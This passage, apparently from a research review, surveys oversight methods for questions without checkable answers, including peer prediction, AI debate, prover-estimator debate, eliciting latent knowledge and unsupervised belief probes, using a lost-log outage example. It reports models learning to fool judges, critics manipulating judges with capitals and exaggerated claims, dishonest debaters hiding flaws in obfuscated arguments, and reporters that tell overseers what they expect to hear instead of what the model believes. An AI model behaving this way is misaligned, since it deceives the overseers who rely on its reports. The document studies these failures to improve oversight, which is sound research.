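This can happen without the copies communicating or intending to cheat, so Karger and colleagues' precautions against collusion, such as keeping team membership secret, don't help. Large teams don't help much either, since 50 copies that search in the same way will probably all find the obscure article or all miss it. Using different models helps only if their mistakes differ, and models that learned from much the same text may make many of the same mistakes.

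Qiu and colleagues respond by making the group large and varied. They prove that honesty is then approximately an equilibrium even when participants have different background beliefs, provided those beliefs are drawn independently from the same population. Copies of one model don't meet that condition. The researchers also tested models from three families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and the method still detected deception, but the deceptive models had been instructed to mislead. In the proof, honesty means reporting one's own answer, so a model that sincerely believes 99% counts as honest. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues describe their answers to collusion and to privately held information as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

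Another reply is to check some answers against the truth. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still encourages honesty when the answer has only a chance of being checked. An overseer could mix outages with hidden logs among those with lost logs, so the AI can't tell which have a known cause. If 10% have a known cause and the overseer scores the rest against another copy that says 99%, the best answer is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 99% = 96%. When the other copy adjusts in the same way, the best answer falls again, and both copies' answers gradually approach 70%.

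That works if training adjusts each copy as though the other's answer were fixed. If training instead rewards the copies for their combined score, they score best when both are overconfident. Even if half the outages have known causes, their best shared answer is about 90%. Rewarding only answers about the outages with known causes avoids this, because each copy's best answer is then 70%, whatever the other answers. When the copies have all seen the same evidence, it is better for the overseer to leave out the reward for agreement. That reward is more useful for respondents like Ruth and Ivan, who each saw something the other did not.

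## Running a debate when neither side can settle the question

An overseer can set AIs against each other instead of rewarding them for agreeing. In debate, two AIs receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements to a judge, who may know far less than either AI, and the judge picks a winner. Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, base the proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. If that claim is true, training AIs to win debates also trains them to answer honestly, and developers can later use an AI's opening answer without holding a debate.

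"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to check the last disputed point, rather than research every destination.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. It recognised 59% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest AI and a lying one each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest AI won on 89% of the pictures, even though a picture counted as a win for the liar if any of the nine wrong digits fooled the judge.

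In the image experiment, both AIs could see the whole image, and neither could fake a pixel. When an outage's log is lost, the AIs have no decisive evidence to reveal. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Each of the 400 outages without logs poses the same problem, with odds of 70 to 30.

### Arguing that nobody can know

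Under the 2018 proposal, the judge should reward an AI that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. If admitting ignorance were enough, an AI could win every debate by saying that nobody knows.

For an outage, Alice might say that the surviving records make the favoured change 70% likely to be the cause but can't settle the question. Bob can refute her by producing a record that does settle it, such as a backup of the log. If he can't, her answer stands, though such a record may still exist. Whether the records can settle the cause is a better subject for debate than the cause itself, because the judge can inspect any record Bob produces.

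Irving and colleagues illustrate justified ignorance with a board game and a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice claims that the game will take too long to resolve. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim. If he doesn't, Alice has shown that the debate is too short to settle the question. A longer debate might settle it, but no debate, however long, can settle a question that depends on a lost log.

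The researchers point out that an overseer can detect only one of the two ways this rule might fail. If AIs always claimed not to know, the overseer would see that the debates were useless. If an AI named a cause when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent couldn't convince the judge of the mistake, the debate would look like a success.

Many arguments also combine several pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They warn that people often find such arguments hard to judge, and say the idea needs testing.

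They leave open how to debate a process that involves chance. A dishonest AI could describe ten coin tosses that all land heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, but the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) presents protocols that can check AI systems whose behaviour is partly random. The protocols address randomness in how an AI works, which is a different problem from a missing record.

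### Why picking a winner rewards overconfidence

Suppose Alice and Bob debate one of the test outages with a hidden log, so the overseer knows the cause. Alice honestly gives the favoured change a 70% probability, and Bob gives it 99%. If the answer nearer the outcome wins, Bob wins whenever the favoured change was the cause, which is 70% of the time. Over the 400 outages, he can expect to win about 280 debates and Alice about 120.

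If Alice says 70%, Bob wins just as often by saying 71% as by saying 99%. Alice can then overtake him with 72%, and training pushes both towards 100%.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem and a solution. In its example, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% wins 98% of the time against an honest one who says 98%. It replaces the simple win with a proper scoring rule and proposes training debaters to maximise their expected score. The table uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a debater gave to what happened.

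| Actual cause | Chance | Alice's score (70%) | Bob's score (99%) | Alice's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured change | 70% | −0.36 | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| Other change | 30% | −1.20 | −4.61 | 3.40 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −1.39 | 0.78 |

Bob still scores higher in most debates, but he loses by so much in the others that an honest debater does better on average. The overseer can keep the game competitive by rewarding each side with its own score minus the other's. Honesty is still the best strategy because neither debater's stated probability affects the other's score.

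Irving and colleagues had noticed a related danger in games with only a winner and a loser. A Go player who is behind may start a reckless fight, because a large loss counts the same as a small one. They suggest that a losing debater might lie for the same reason, and that judges could discourage this by awarding points on a scale.

When the log is really lost, the overseer has no outcome to score the debaters against, and has to average each debater's two possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities after the debate.

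A judge who ends at 70% gives Alice the same average lead of 0.78. Even a judge who ends at 85% favors her answer over Bob's 99% by 0.22. Bob's answer scores higher only if he gets the judge above about 91%.

That margin offers limited reassurance because Bob can adjust his answer. If he expects to persuade the judge that the probability is 85%, his best answer is 85%, which outscores Alice's 70% by 0.06. The scoring rule then rewards predicting what the judge will believe, so an honest 70% scores best only if the judge also ends at 70%. Peer prediction has a similar weakness when respondents expect others to be biased.

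A debate can legitimately change a judge's mind if the judge has misread the list of files. But if the judge already understood the surviving evidence, a rise in confidence from 70% to 85% is due only to persuasion.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate can also fail to settle a question even when the evidence determines the answer. Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people on short physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

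Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows such factors exist, without finding them, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and that it has none above X.

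At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Whichever claim the debate turns to, the dishonest debater can split its range in half again. A debater who always knew which half to challenge could factor the number. If the argument divides the numbers into a million ranges, a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains a mistake, without saying where. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater says that their own is sound and that the other contains an error they can't locate. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof is right, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

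Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart in physics. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. Some of the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

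They also give a method in formal logic for defending any false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that is 50% likely to be true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The debater can then defend each assertion the same way, using another such statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which.

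Enough computation would find the false step in the RSA-2048 argument, but it would not find the cause of an outage whose log is lost. The honest side in the RSA-2048 debate is also certain that the conclusion is wrong and unsure only where the error lies, whereas in the outage debate it is unsure of the conclusion itself.

Barnes and Christiano's rules let a debater express that difference. An honest debater on RSA-2048 might give each of the two claims a 50% probability, which could suggest a 25% chance that both are true. Under the rules, the debater therefore gives the probability of the second claim if the first is true, which here is zero. An honest debater on the outage can't be that certain.

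The judge may still be unable to tell who is being honest. In both cases, one side says the remaining chance of error is small enough to accept a conclusion, the other says it is too large, and neither can point to a decisive mistake. If the judge classified every such question as unresolvable, a dishonest AI could avoid losing by making its argument long enough. The overseer's original sorting test is safer because it depends on whether the record that would settle the question is gone, not on whether the debate reached a stalemate.

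### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced a protocol that doesn't require the honest side to find a hidden flaw. In the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, it works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into smaller claims that would together decide it.
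3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If Alice correctly said which way Bob's first figure was wrong, she gains in proportion to the gap between the two figures. If she got the direction wrong, she loses by the same rule. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim. Later rounds count for more. In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim is true, and this verdict replaces Bob's new figure.

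Suppose Alice correctly says that a change caused an outage, and she has three independent records, any two of which would be enough to prove it. Bob dishonestly gives her claim a 20% chance of being true. If he then admits that each record has a 90% chance of being genuine, his figures imply about 97% for the claim, and Alice gains from the 77-point gap. He could stay consistent by giving each record only a 29% chance. But Alice can then choose one for the judge to check, and if it is genuine, she gains from the 71-point gap between 29% and 100%, in a round that counts for more.

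Now suppose Alice is dishonest and offers four claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each claim a 75% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. Alice chooses one and says that 75% is too low. Three times out of four the claim is true and she gains 0.25; otherwise she loses 0.75. Her average gain is zero, even though Bob never had to find the false claim.

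The paper proves that Bob, using a limited amount of computation relative to Alice's, can always find probabilities that she can't exploit much on average. The limit is practical only if each round has few smaller claims, because it grows more than eightfold with each added claim.

The protocol also requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument that rests on three genuine records, any two of which are enough, has a ρ of 1.5. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies in a scientific literature find that a drug works, and ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies find this.

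Stability determines how many debates are needed before training gets a useful signal. The number grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, so five rounds require about 8 debates when ρ is 1.5, about 1,000 when ρ is 4, and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

If the only argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects that answer along with the false ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider this the safe way to fail. They show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but they don't know how often real questions have it. Barnes, commenting on their post, praised the technical work but said the protocol doesn't solve the examples that revealed the problem in 2020. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

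The proof applies to questions for which a checkable proof of either "yes" or "no" exists, and it assumes that Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly. It doesn't cover an outage whose log is lost, because no checkable proof of either answer exists.

An overseer who used the protocol anyway would run into two problems. The first is that Alice has to answer yes or no, so she can't say 70%. Her opening reward depends on matching a random draw from Bob's probability, and she matches it most often by naming the favoured change every time. Bob's probability records the uncertainty, but the training is meant to produce good answers from Alice. The second problem is that the judge has to rule in the last round on something no record can confirm. If the judge always rules for the favoured change, Bob learns to say 100%. The overseer would need to report Bob's probability alongside Alice's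 answer and let the judge give a probability in the last round, though the proof doesn't cover that version either.

### Unclear questions and mistaken judges

Some of the physics problems in Barnes and Christiano's tests could be read in more than one way, so debaters could end up arguing about what the question meant. The researchers added a "question-definer", a person who decides what the question means. The definer sees the debaters' questions about the wording, but not the debate or the correct answer. The definer should know about as much physics as the judge, and reads other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications are normal.

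If a bug in one change needed traffic from the other to trigger it, a definer could rule that "the cause" means the change with the bug. Because the definer hasn't seen the debate, neither side can easily get a ruling designed to help it.

The proof for prover-estimator debate assumes that the judge is right about the simplest claims. Real judges make mistakes, and the effect depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a judge has a 1% chance of error on each simple claim. In a stable argument, each level can multiply that chance by at most ρ. If ρ is 1.5, the conclusion has at most about an 8% chance of being wrong after five levels. If ρ is 4, the limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

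Systematic mistakes are worse because an AI can exploit them. If a judge always gets the same 10 of 1,000 simple claims wrong, an AI choosing at random will reach one of them 1% of the time, but an AI that knows the judge's weaknesses can aim for one in every debate. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised this problem, giving the example of people who rate every negative-sounding claim as improbable. Irving replied that whether the result would be safe if someone worked through every branch of the argument, with the judge's mistakes included, is a separate question from whether debate reproduces that result. A systematic bias can make the result itself unsafe, and then even a perfect debate wouldn't help. Irving called this "a big issue" and hoped that some protocols could withstand certain kinds of bias.

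When logs are lost, the most damaging bias is a preference for definite answers. A judge who always treats "nobody can tell" as the losing answer will be right about the 600 outages with logs and wrong about all 400 without them. A majority vote among several judges, one of Irving and colleagues' remedies for biased judging, won't help if they all share the preference. Another of their suggestions, finding out which questions judges can't decide with confidence, fits better.

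### What experiments have let judges say

In most experiments, the judge has either chosen an answer or called one right or wrong. In the earliest physics debates, described in the *Writeup* that preceded *Debate update*, one person defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. The aim was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Two 2022 papers by Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

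Later results were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped in studies where the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, and that the advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding and quoting the decisive evidence, which they can't do when the evidence was in a log that has been lost.

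Elasky and colleagues tested debates in which the judge could see the whole problem. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with letting the first model argue for its solution unopposed. Debate improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. In those pairs, judges approved wrong solutions less often. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement.

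Debate made no clear difference for the other two pairs. Their critics were no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judges often repeated what the critic said without checking it. With one pair, judges did their own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update that adds mathematics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say that success depends on the judge being above a certain level of ability.

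The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but it suggests that debate would help little with the lost-log outages. A critic with the same records can't identify the cause more than 70% of the time on average. A judge who already names the favoured change is equally accurate, so the critic can't improve on that judge's answers. A critic could still help by pointing out that a report claims more certainty than the records support, but a judge who rules only on whether the stated cause is right gives no credit for that.

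Training can also teach the critic to manipulate the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments by Google DeepMind in August 2026 in which a model solved mathematics problems and its reward depended on whether a language-model judge accepted the solution. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy rose further and then levelled off. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy from training with the judge alone and the peak from training with the correct answers.

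The critics pointed out real mistakes, but they also wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's visible statements, because in preliminary runs without that limit the critic fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie, because they keep only the first model's opening answer after training. That is reasonable if the judge can usually see through the lies. But when the logs of an outage have been lost, a critic can truthfully say that no record proves the favoured change caused it, and can attack an honest "70%" for failing to name a cause. A judge limited to "correct" or "incorrect" has no suitable verdict for the honest answer.

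Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closer to a debate that allows for uncertainty. They trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The estimator gave probabilities, and training used the Brier score to improve them. A stronger model stood in for the judge and ruled on the simplest claims.

The estimator's probabilities didn't improve reliably, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. In one example, it gave probabilities near 50% at every stage, even though it had the passage. The prover often broke claims into pieces that had little to do with them, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. A few of the estimator's scores before training looked perfect only because it had failed to give a valid probability and the software had recorded no error. The main experiments used models with 1 billion parameters, and versions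 with 3 and 8 billion did little better. Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the theory, but the results do show that a good scoring rule isn't enough if the model can't learn from it.

The physics problems, reading passages, programs, puzzles and mathematics in these tests all had known answers, so the results can't show whether debate would keep an honest 70% estimate at 70% when the question can't be settled. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one goal of debate is a human judge calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes. Researchers could test for that calibration using the outages with hidden logs.

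The overseer could have two AIs debate the cause using only the remaining records, and ask the judge for a probability before and after the debate. The overseer would also include outages with intact logs, so that the judge couldn't do well by always saying 70%. Suppose 70% was the correct probability for the hidden-log outages, and judges moved from 70% to 85% on them. Their average Brier loss would rise from 0.21 to about 0.23, and the overseer would know that the debates were making judges more confident but not better informed.

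## Asking for what the model itself believes

When nobody can find out what caused an outage, the overseer can still ask the AI what it believes about the cause. An AI that thinks a particular change is 70% likely to be at fault reports honestly if it says 70%. If it has no view, it reports honestly by saying so. Honesty is a weaker aim than accuracy, because an AI can honestly report a false belief, but whether a report is honest doesn't depend on what actually caused the outage.

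Asking a model what it believes makes sense only if it has something like a belief to report. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three settings with inconclusive evidence: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases per setting. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. The researchers inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers about a case and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. The probabilities that capable models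 stated outright were a fairly good measure of their inferred degrees of belief.

A model usually has a belief of its own to report, and consistency checks can help confirm that it does. But a model that always answered as its user expected could also pass those checks, and its answers would then consistently reflect the user's belief instead of its own.

### Answers that only have to score well

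Paul Christiano's idea of inaccessible information explains how this could happen. He informally calls information accessible if the overseer can check it, or if the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly would also supply it, and inaccessible otherwise. Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say next. They can compare its predictions with her words. To predict well, the model may need to represent her thoughts, but nobody can check a description of them, and the prediction task doesn't reward the extra work of learning to describe them.

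The developers could also reward the model for plausible, consistent answers about Alice's thoughts. A model that translated its internal picture of Alice into words would score well, but so would a model that gave whatever answer it predicted its trainer would prefer. A model that understands its training can make that prediction, and this second policy might be easier to learn than translation. On checkable questions the second policy also gives correct answers, because those score best, so good results there can't show which policy the model has learned.

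### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, turned this worry into a research problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. If it predicts a normal picture because a thief will tamper with the camera, it must represent the tampering somehow, but people watching the predicted video see a safe diamond. The researchers want a second part, the reporter, to use what the predictor has worked out to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

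The obvious approach is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to label confidently, and hope it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Both give the same answers on the training examples if people label every one correctly, so training doesn't favor either. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

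Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who has secretly tampered with the camera knows what happened even though onlookers don't, so that person's labels penalise a reporter that answers as the onlookers would. But the reporter could instead learn to simulate a better-informed person. Giving the labellers AI assistants improves the labels further, but the same problem remains wherever the predictor knows something that even assisted people don't.

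An AI trained on outages with hidden logs could likewise learn to predict the answer key instead of answering honestly. Both approaches give the same answers as long as the key comes from real logs. If a log is really lost, the key could only be the engineers' best guess, which always names the favoured change. An AI that predicts the key would then name that change with near certainty, where an honest one would say 70%.

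Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their running example, an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind is asked whether the sun was shining. Neither the AI nor its developers have a measurement of sunshine, so no reward can depend on it directly. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so training might still produce honest agents most of the time. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model.

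A later paper, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), proposes that developers expose the model to evaluators of varying quality during training, then ask it in use for what an ideal evaluator would want. When a log is lost, the answer depends largely on who counts as ideal. An evaluator who had read the log would accept only the true cause, so the request encourages the model to guess. If the ideal evaluator instead had only the surviving records and judged them perfectly, they would accept an answer of 70%.

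### The two reporters on a lost-log outage

The direct translator reports what the AI believes and the human simulator reports what the engineers would say, so their answers differ only when the AI and the engineers disagree.

| Situation | Direct translator's probability for the favoured change | Human simulator's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The AI and the engineers have the same records and both judge them well | 70% | 70% |
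| The AI read the log before the system overwrote it, and the log blamed the other change | 0% | 70% |
| The AI has found a pattern in the file lists that the engineers missed | 95% | 70% |
| The engineers read too much into the file lists | 70% | 99% |
| The AI has a false belief about which changes cause outages | 99% | 70% |

If the AI knows no more than the engineers about any of the 400 outages, both reporters say 70% every time, and an overseer can't tell which one is answering, however the answers are graded. The difference appears later, when an AI that has read a log doesn't report its contents because the engineers wouldn't have known them. As the false belief in the last row shows, the honest reporter can also be the less accurate one.

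Overseers can create cases in which a direct translator and a simulator give different answers. For 50 outages in the test set, engineers could let the AI read the logs, then delete the logs and ask about the causes as if nobody had seen them. A direct translator would name the right cause in all 50. A simulator of engineers without logs would give the favoured change a 70% probability each time, though that change caused only about 35 of the outages. This test would catch an AI that imitates uninformed engineers, but an AI that predicts the answer key would pass.

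Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if it is clearly wrong and the model knows better, so their definition also misses overconfident guesses. Suppose an AI investigates 400 outages. For each one, it is 70% confident that a particular change was the cause, but it reports that change as the cause without qualification. About 120 of the reports are wrong, but the AI doesn't know which ones. None of them counts as a failure, even though all 400 overstate the AI's confidence. Asking the AI for a probability fixes this, because it would know that "100%" was wrong.

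Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, in the hope of penalising simulators that ignore most of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample. A reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the evidence, in proportion to their probability. For the 400 outages, it would name the favoured change about 280 times and the other about 120 times. Those totals match the truth and the answers look like detailed knowledge, but only 58% would be right, fewer than if the reporter had always named the favoured change.

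### Looking for beliefs without labels

A model may say what its grader will approve rather than what it believes, so researchers can try to read its beliefs from its activations instead. Training an ordinary probe requires labelled examples, but nobody has labels for the questions supervisors can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed replacing the labels with the rule that a claim and its negation can't both be true.

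Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". It records the model's activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe turns each activation into a probability, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", and training minimises

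[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that assigns 50% to every statement would meet this condition, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero.

That second term penalises honest uncertainty. For the claim that the favoured change caused an outage, the loss is as follows.

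| Probability for the claim | Probability for its negation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.023 |
| 70% | 15% | 0.045 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.090 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

The loss is lowest when the probe is certain, and its formula includes no outcomes, so it pushes the probe toward certainty equally whether the evidence supports 51% or 99%. If the probe's answer for a claim is fixed at 70%, the loss is lowest when its answer for the negation is 15%, although the two then add up to only 85%. Training can also raise the probe's confidence without teaching it anything. Multiplying its weights by four turns a 70% answer into 97%. A proper scoring rule would penalize that once the outcomes were known, but this method never uses them.

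The method was 71% accurate on ten sets of questions, averaged over five models that are now very old. The models' own answers were 67% accurate, and a probe trained with the correct labels was 84% accurate. When the researchers put wrong answers into one model's prompt, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80% to 71%, while the method's accuracy didn't fall. This was good evidence that activations can hold information missing from the output. But the questions had clear answers, and Burns and colleagues left calibration and less clear-cut questions to future work.

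*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. Take any feature that divides the questions in two, such as whether an outage happened on an even-numbered day. A probe that assigns 100% to "yes" on even days and 100% to "no" on odd days is consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. Training might never find such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to chance, and many detected the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The researchers point out that these probes might only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

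They expect stricter consistency tests to have the same problem, because a capable model probably represents what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as its own. If so, the probe could again act as a human simulator, reporting what a person would believe instead of what the model believes.

The 400 outages would be a particularly bad case. If the AI holds the same 70% belief about all of them, that belief is part of the average activation, and subtracting the average removes it. Only the other differences between the outages remain, and the loss rewards the probe for being certain about one of those. Experiments only partly support this kind of worry. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on mathematics solutions that were all correct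 did much worse than probes trained on an even mix of correct and wrong ones. Probes trained on solutions that were all wrong did about as well as usual or better, which surprised the researchers.

Internal coherence maximisation, which Anthropic described in 2025, works with labels instead of a probe. The algorithm labels examples one at a time as true or false and uses a score to decide whether to keep each new label. The score is higher when the labels are logically consistent and the model can predict them from one another. Anthropic found that the method could match or exceed training on human labels for some tasks, but can't bring out a concept that isn't already prominent in the model.

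For the outages with lost logs, the most predictable set of labels is incorrect. Someone who knew the true causes of 399 of the outages could predict the last one with only 70% confidence. If all 399 labels instead named the favoured change, the last label would be obvious. A search for mutually predictable labels would therefore tend to produce the uniform set, which is wrong about roughly 120 outages and can't express 70% confidence.

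Easy-to-hard training is the same as the vault researchers' first approach. Developers train the AI on questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and hope that what it learns carries over to harder questions. The 600 outages with logs could serve as the easy questions. But all 600 have certain answers, so the training includes no examples of how to respond when the records are insufficient.

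### Mathematics mixed with politics

Canavan and colleagues tested whether these methods give less confident scores when a question has no answer to find. They mixed right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims typical of American liberals or conservatives. They had a language model rewrite the political claims as answers to questions and keep only value judgements, which nobody could mark as correct or incorrect. Each method gave every item a truth score. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and political claims in between.

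The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which answered without reasoning first. The researchers tried contrast-consistent search, easy-to-hard training, a mixture of the two, and several ways of combining many probes. They also tried a prompting method that labels examples, feeds the labels back to the model as a guide, and repeats. This method resembles internal coherence maximisation but uses much less compute.

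They measured two things. One was how well the scores separated right solutions from wrong ones. The other, relative confidence, compares the spread of the mathematics scores G with that of the political scores P:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where Var is the variance and μ the average. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two kinds of item. If every political claim gets the average mathematics score, the result is 100%. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%.

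Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well (AUC above 0.8). If the political and mathematics scores have the same average, a result below 60% means the political scores were at least 82% as spread out, which indicates about as much confidence on value judgements as on arithmetic.

The methods failed in different ways. The prompting method did well on mathematics but treated political claims the same way, and marked all the liberal answers as correct, according to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post about the experiment. Contrast-consistent search mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics. One combination of probes did poorly on the mathematics. A probe trained with correct labels, and with a target of 50% for political claims, did well, so a probe can get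 suitable scores from the model's activations. But training it required someone to say in advance which items had no answer.

The relative-confidence measure also has a weakness. It penalises a spread of scores more than uniform certainty, the error an AI makes when it always blames the favoured change. Suppose a method scores right solutions +1, wrong ones −1 and every political claim +1. It is as confident in every political claim as in correct arithmetic, yet its relative confidence is 67%, higher than any of the tested methods achieved.

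Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, and that the large difference between the two subjects led some methods to sort items by source. They didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, or models that deliberately interfere with the test. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the most capable models now hold more coherent beliefs, at least when asked directly.

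Value questions also represent only one of the five reasons an answer may be missing, that no single right answer exists. A method that gave every lost-log outage a neutral 50% would do well on the political test but ignore the evidence in the file lists. A harder test would mix the 600 outages that have logs with the 400 whose logs are hidden, since all the items concern the same subject and the right response to the uncertain ones is 70% rather than 50%.

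## Auditing for guesses and deciding without an answer

Before anyone relies on an AI, its overseer can test for confident guessing by planting questions from which it has removed the evidence needed to settle them. For the outages, the overseer could take 200 with intact logs and prepare two versions of each, one complete and one without the log. Separate copies of the AI answer the two versions, so that the copy answering without the log has never seen it. The overseer then compares how confident the AI is in the two answers for each outage. The table assumes that, in all 200 outages, the evidence left without the log makes the favoured change 70% likely to be the cause.

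| Average confidence with the log | Average confidence without it | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | None visible |
| 99% | 96% | The AI guesses confidently when the evidence is missing |
| 70% | 70% | The AI isn't using the log |
| 99% | 50% | The AI isn't using the list of changed files |

An average of 70% might mean 90% in half the outages and 50% in the rest, so the overseer has to look at individual pairs. It also helps to prepare a third version, with an irrelevant file removed instead of the log. If the AI's confidence falls there too, it is reacting to any missing file, relevant or not.

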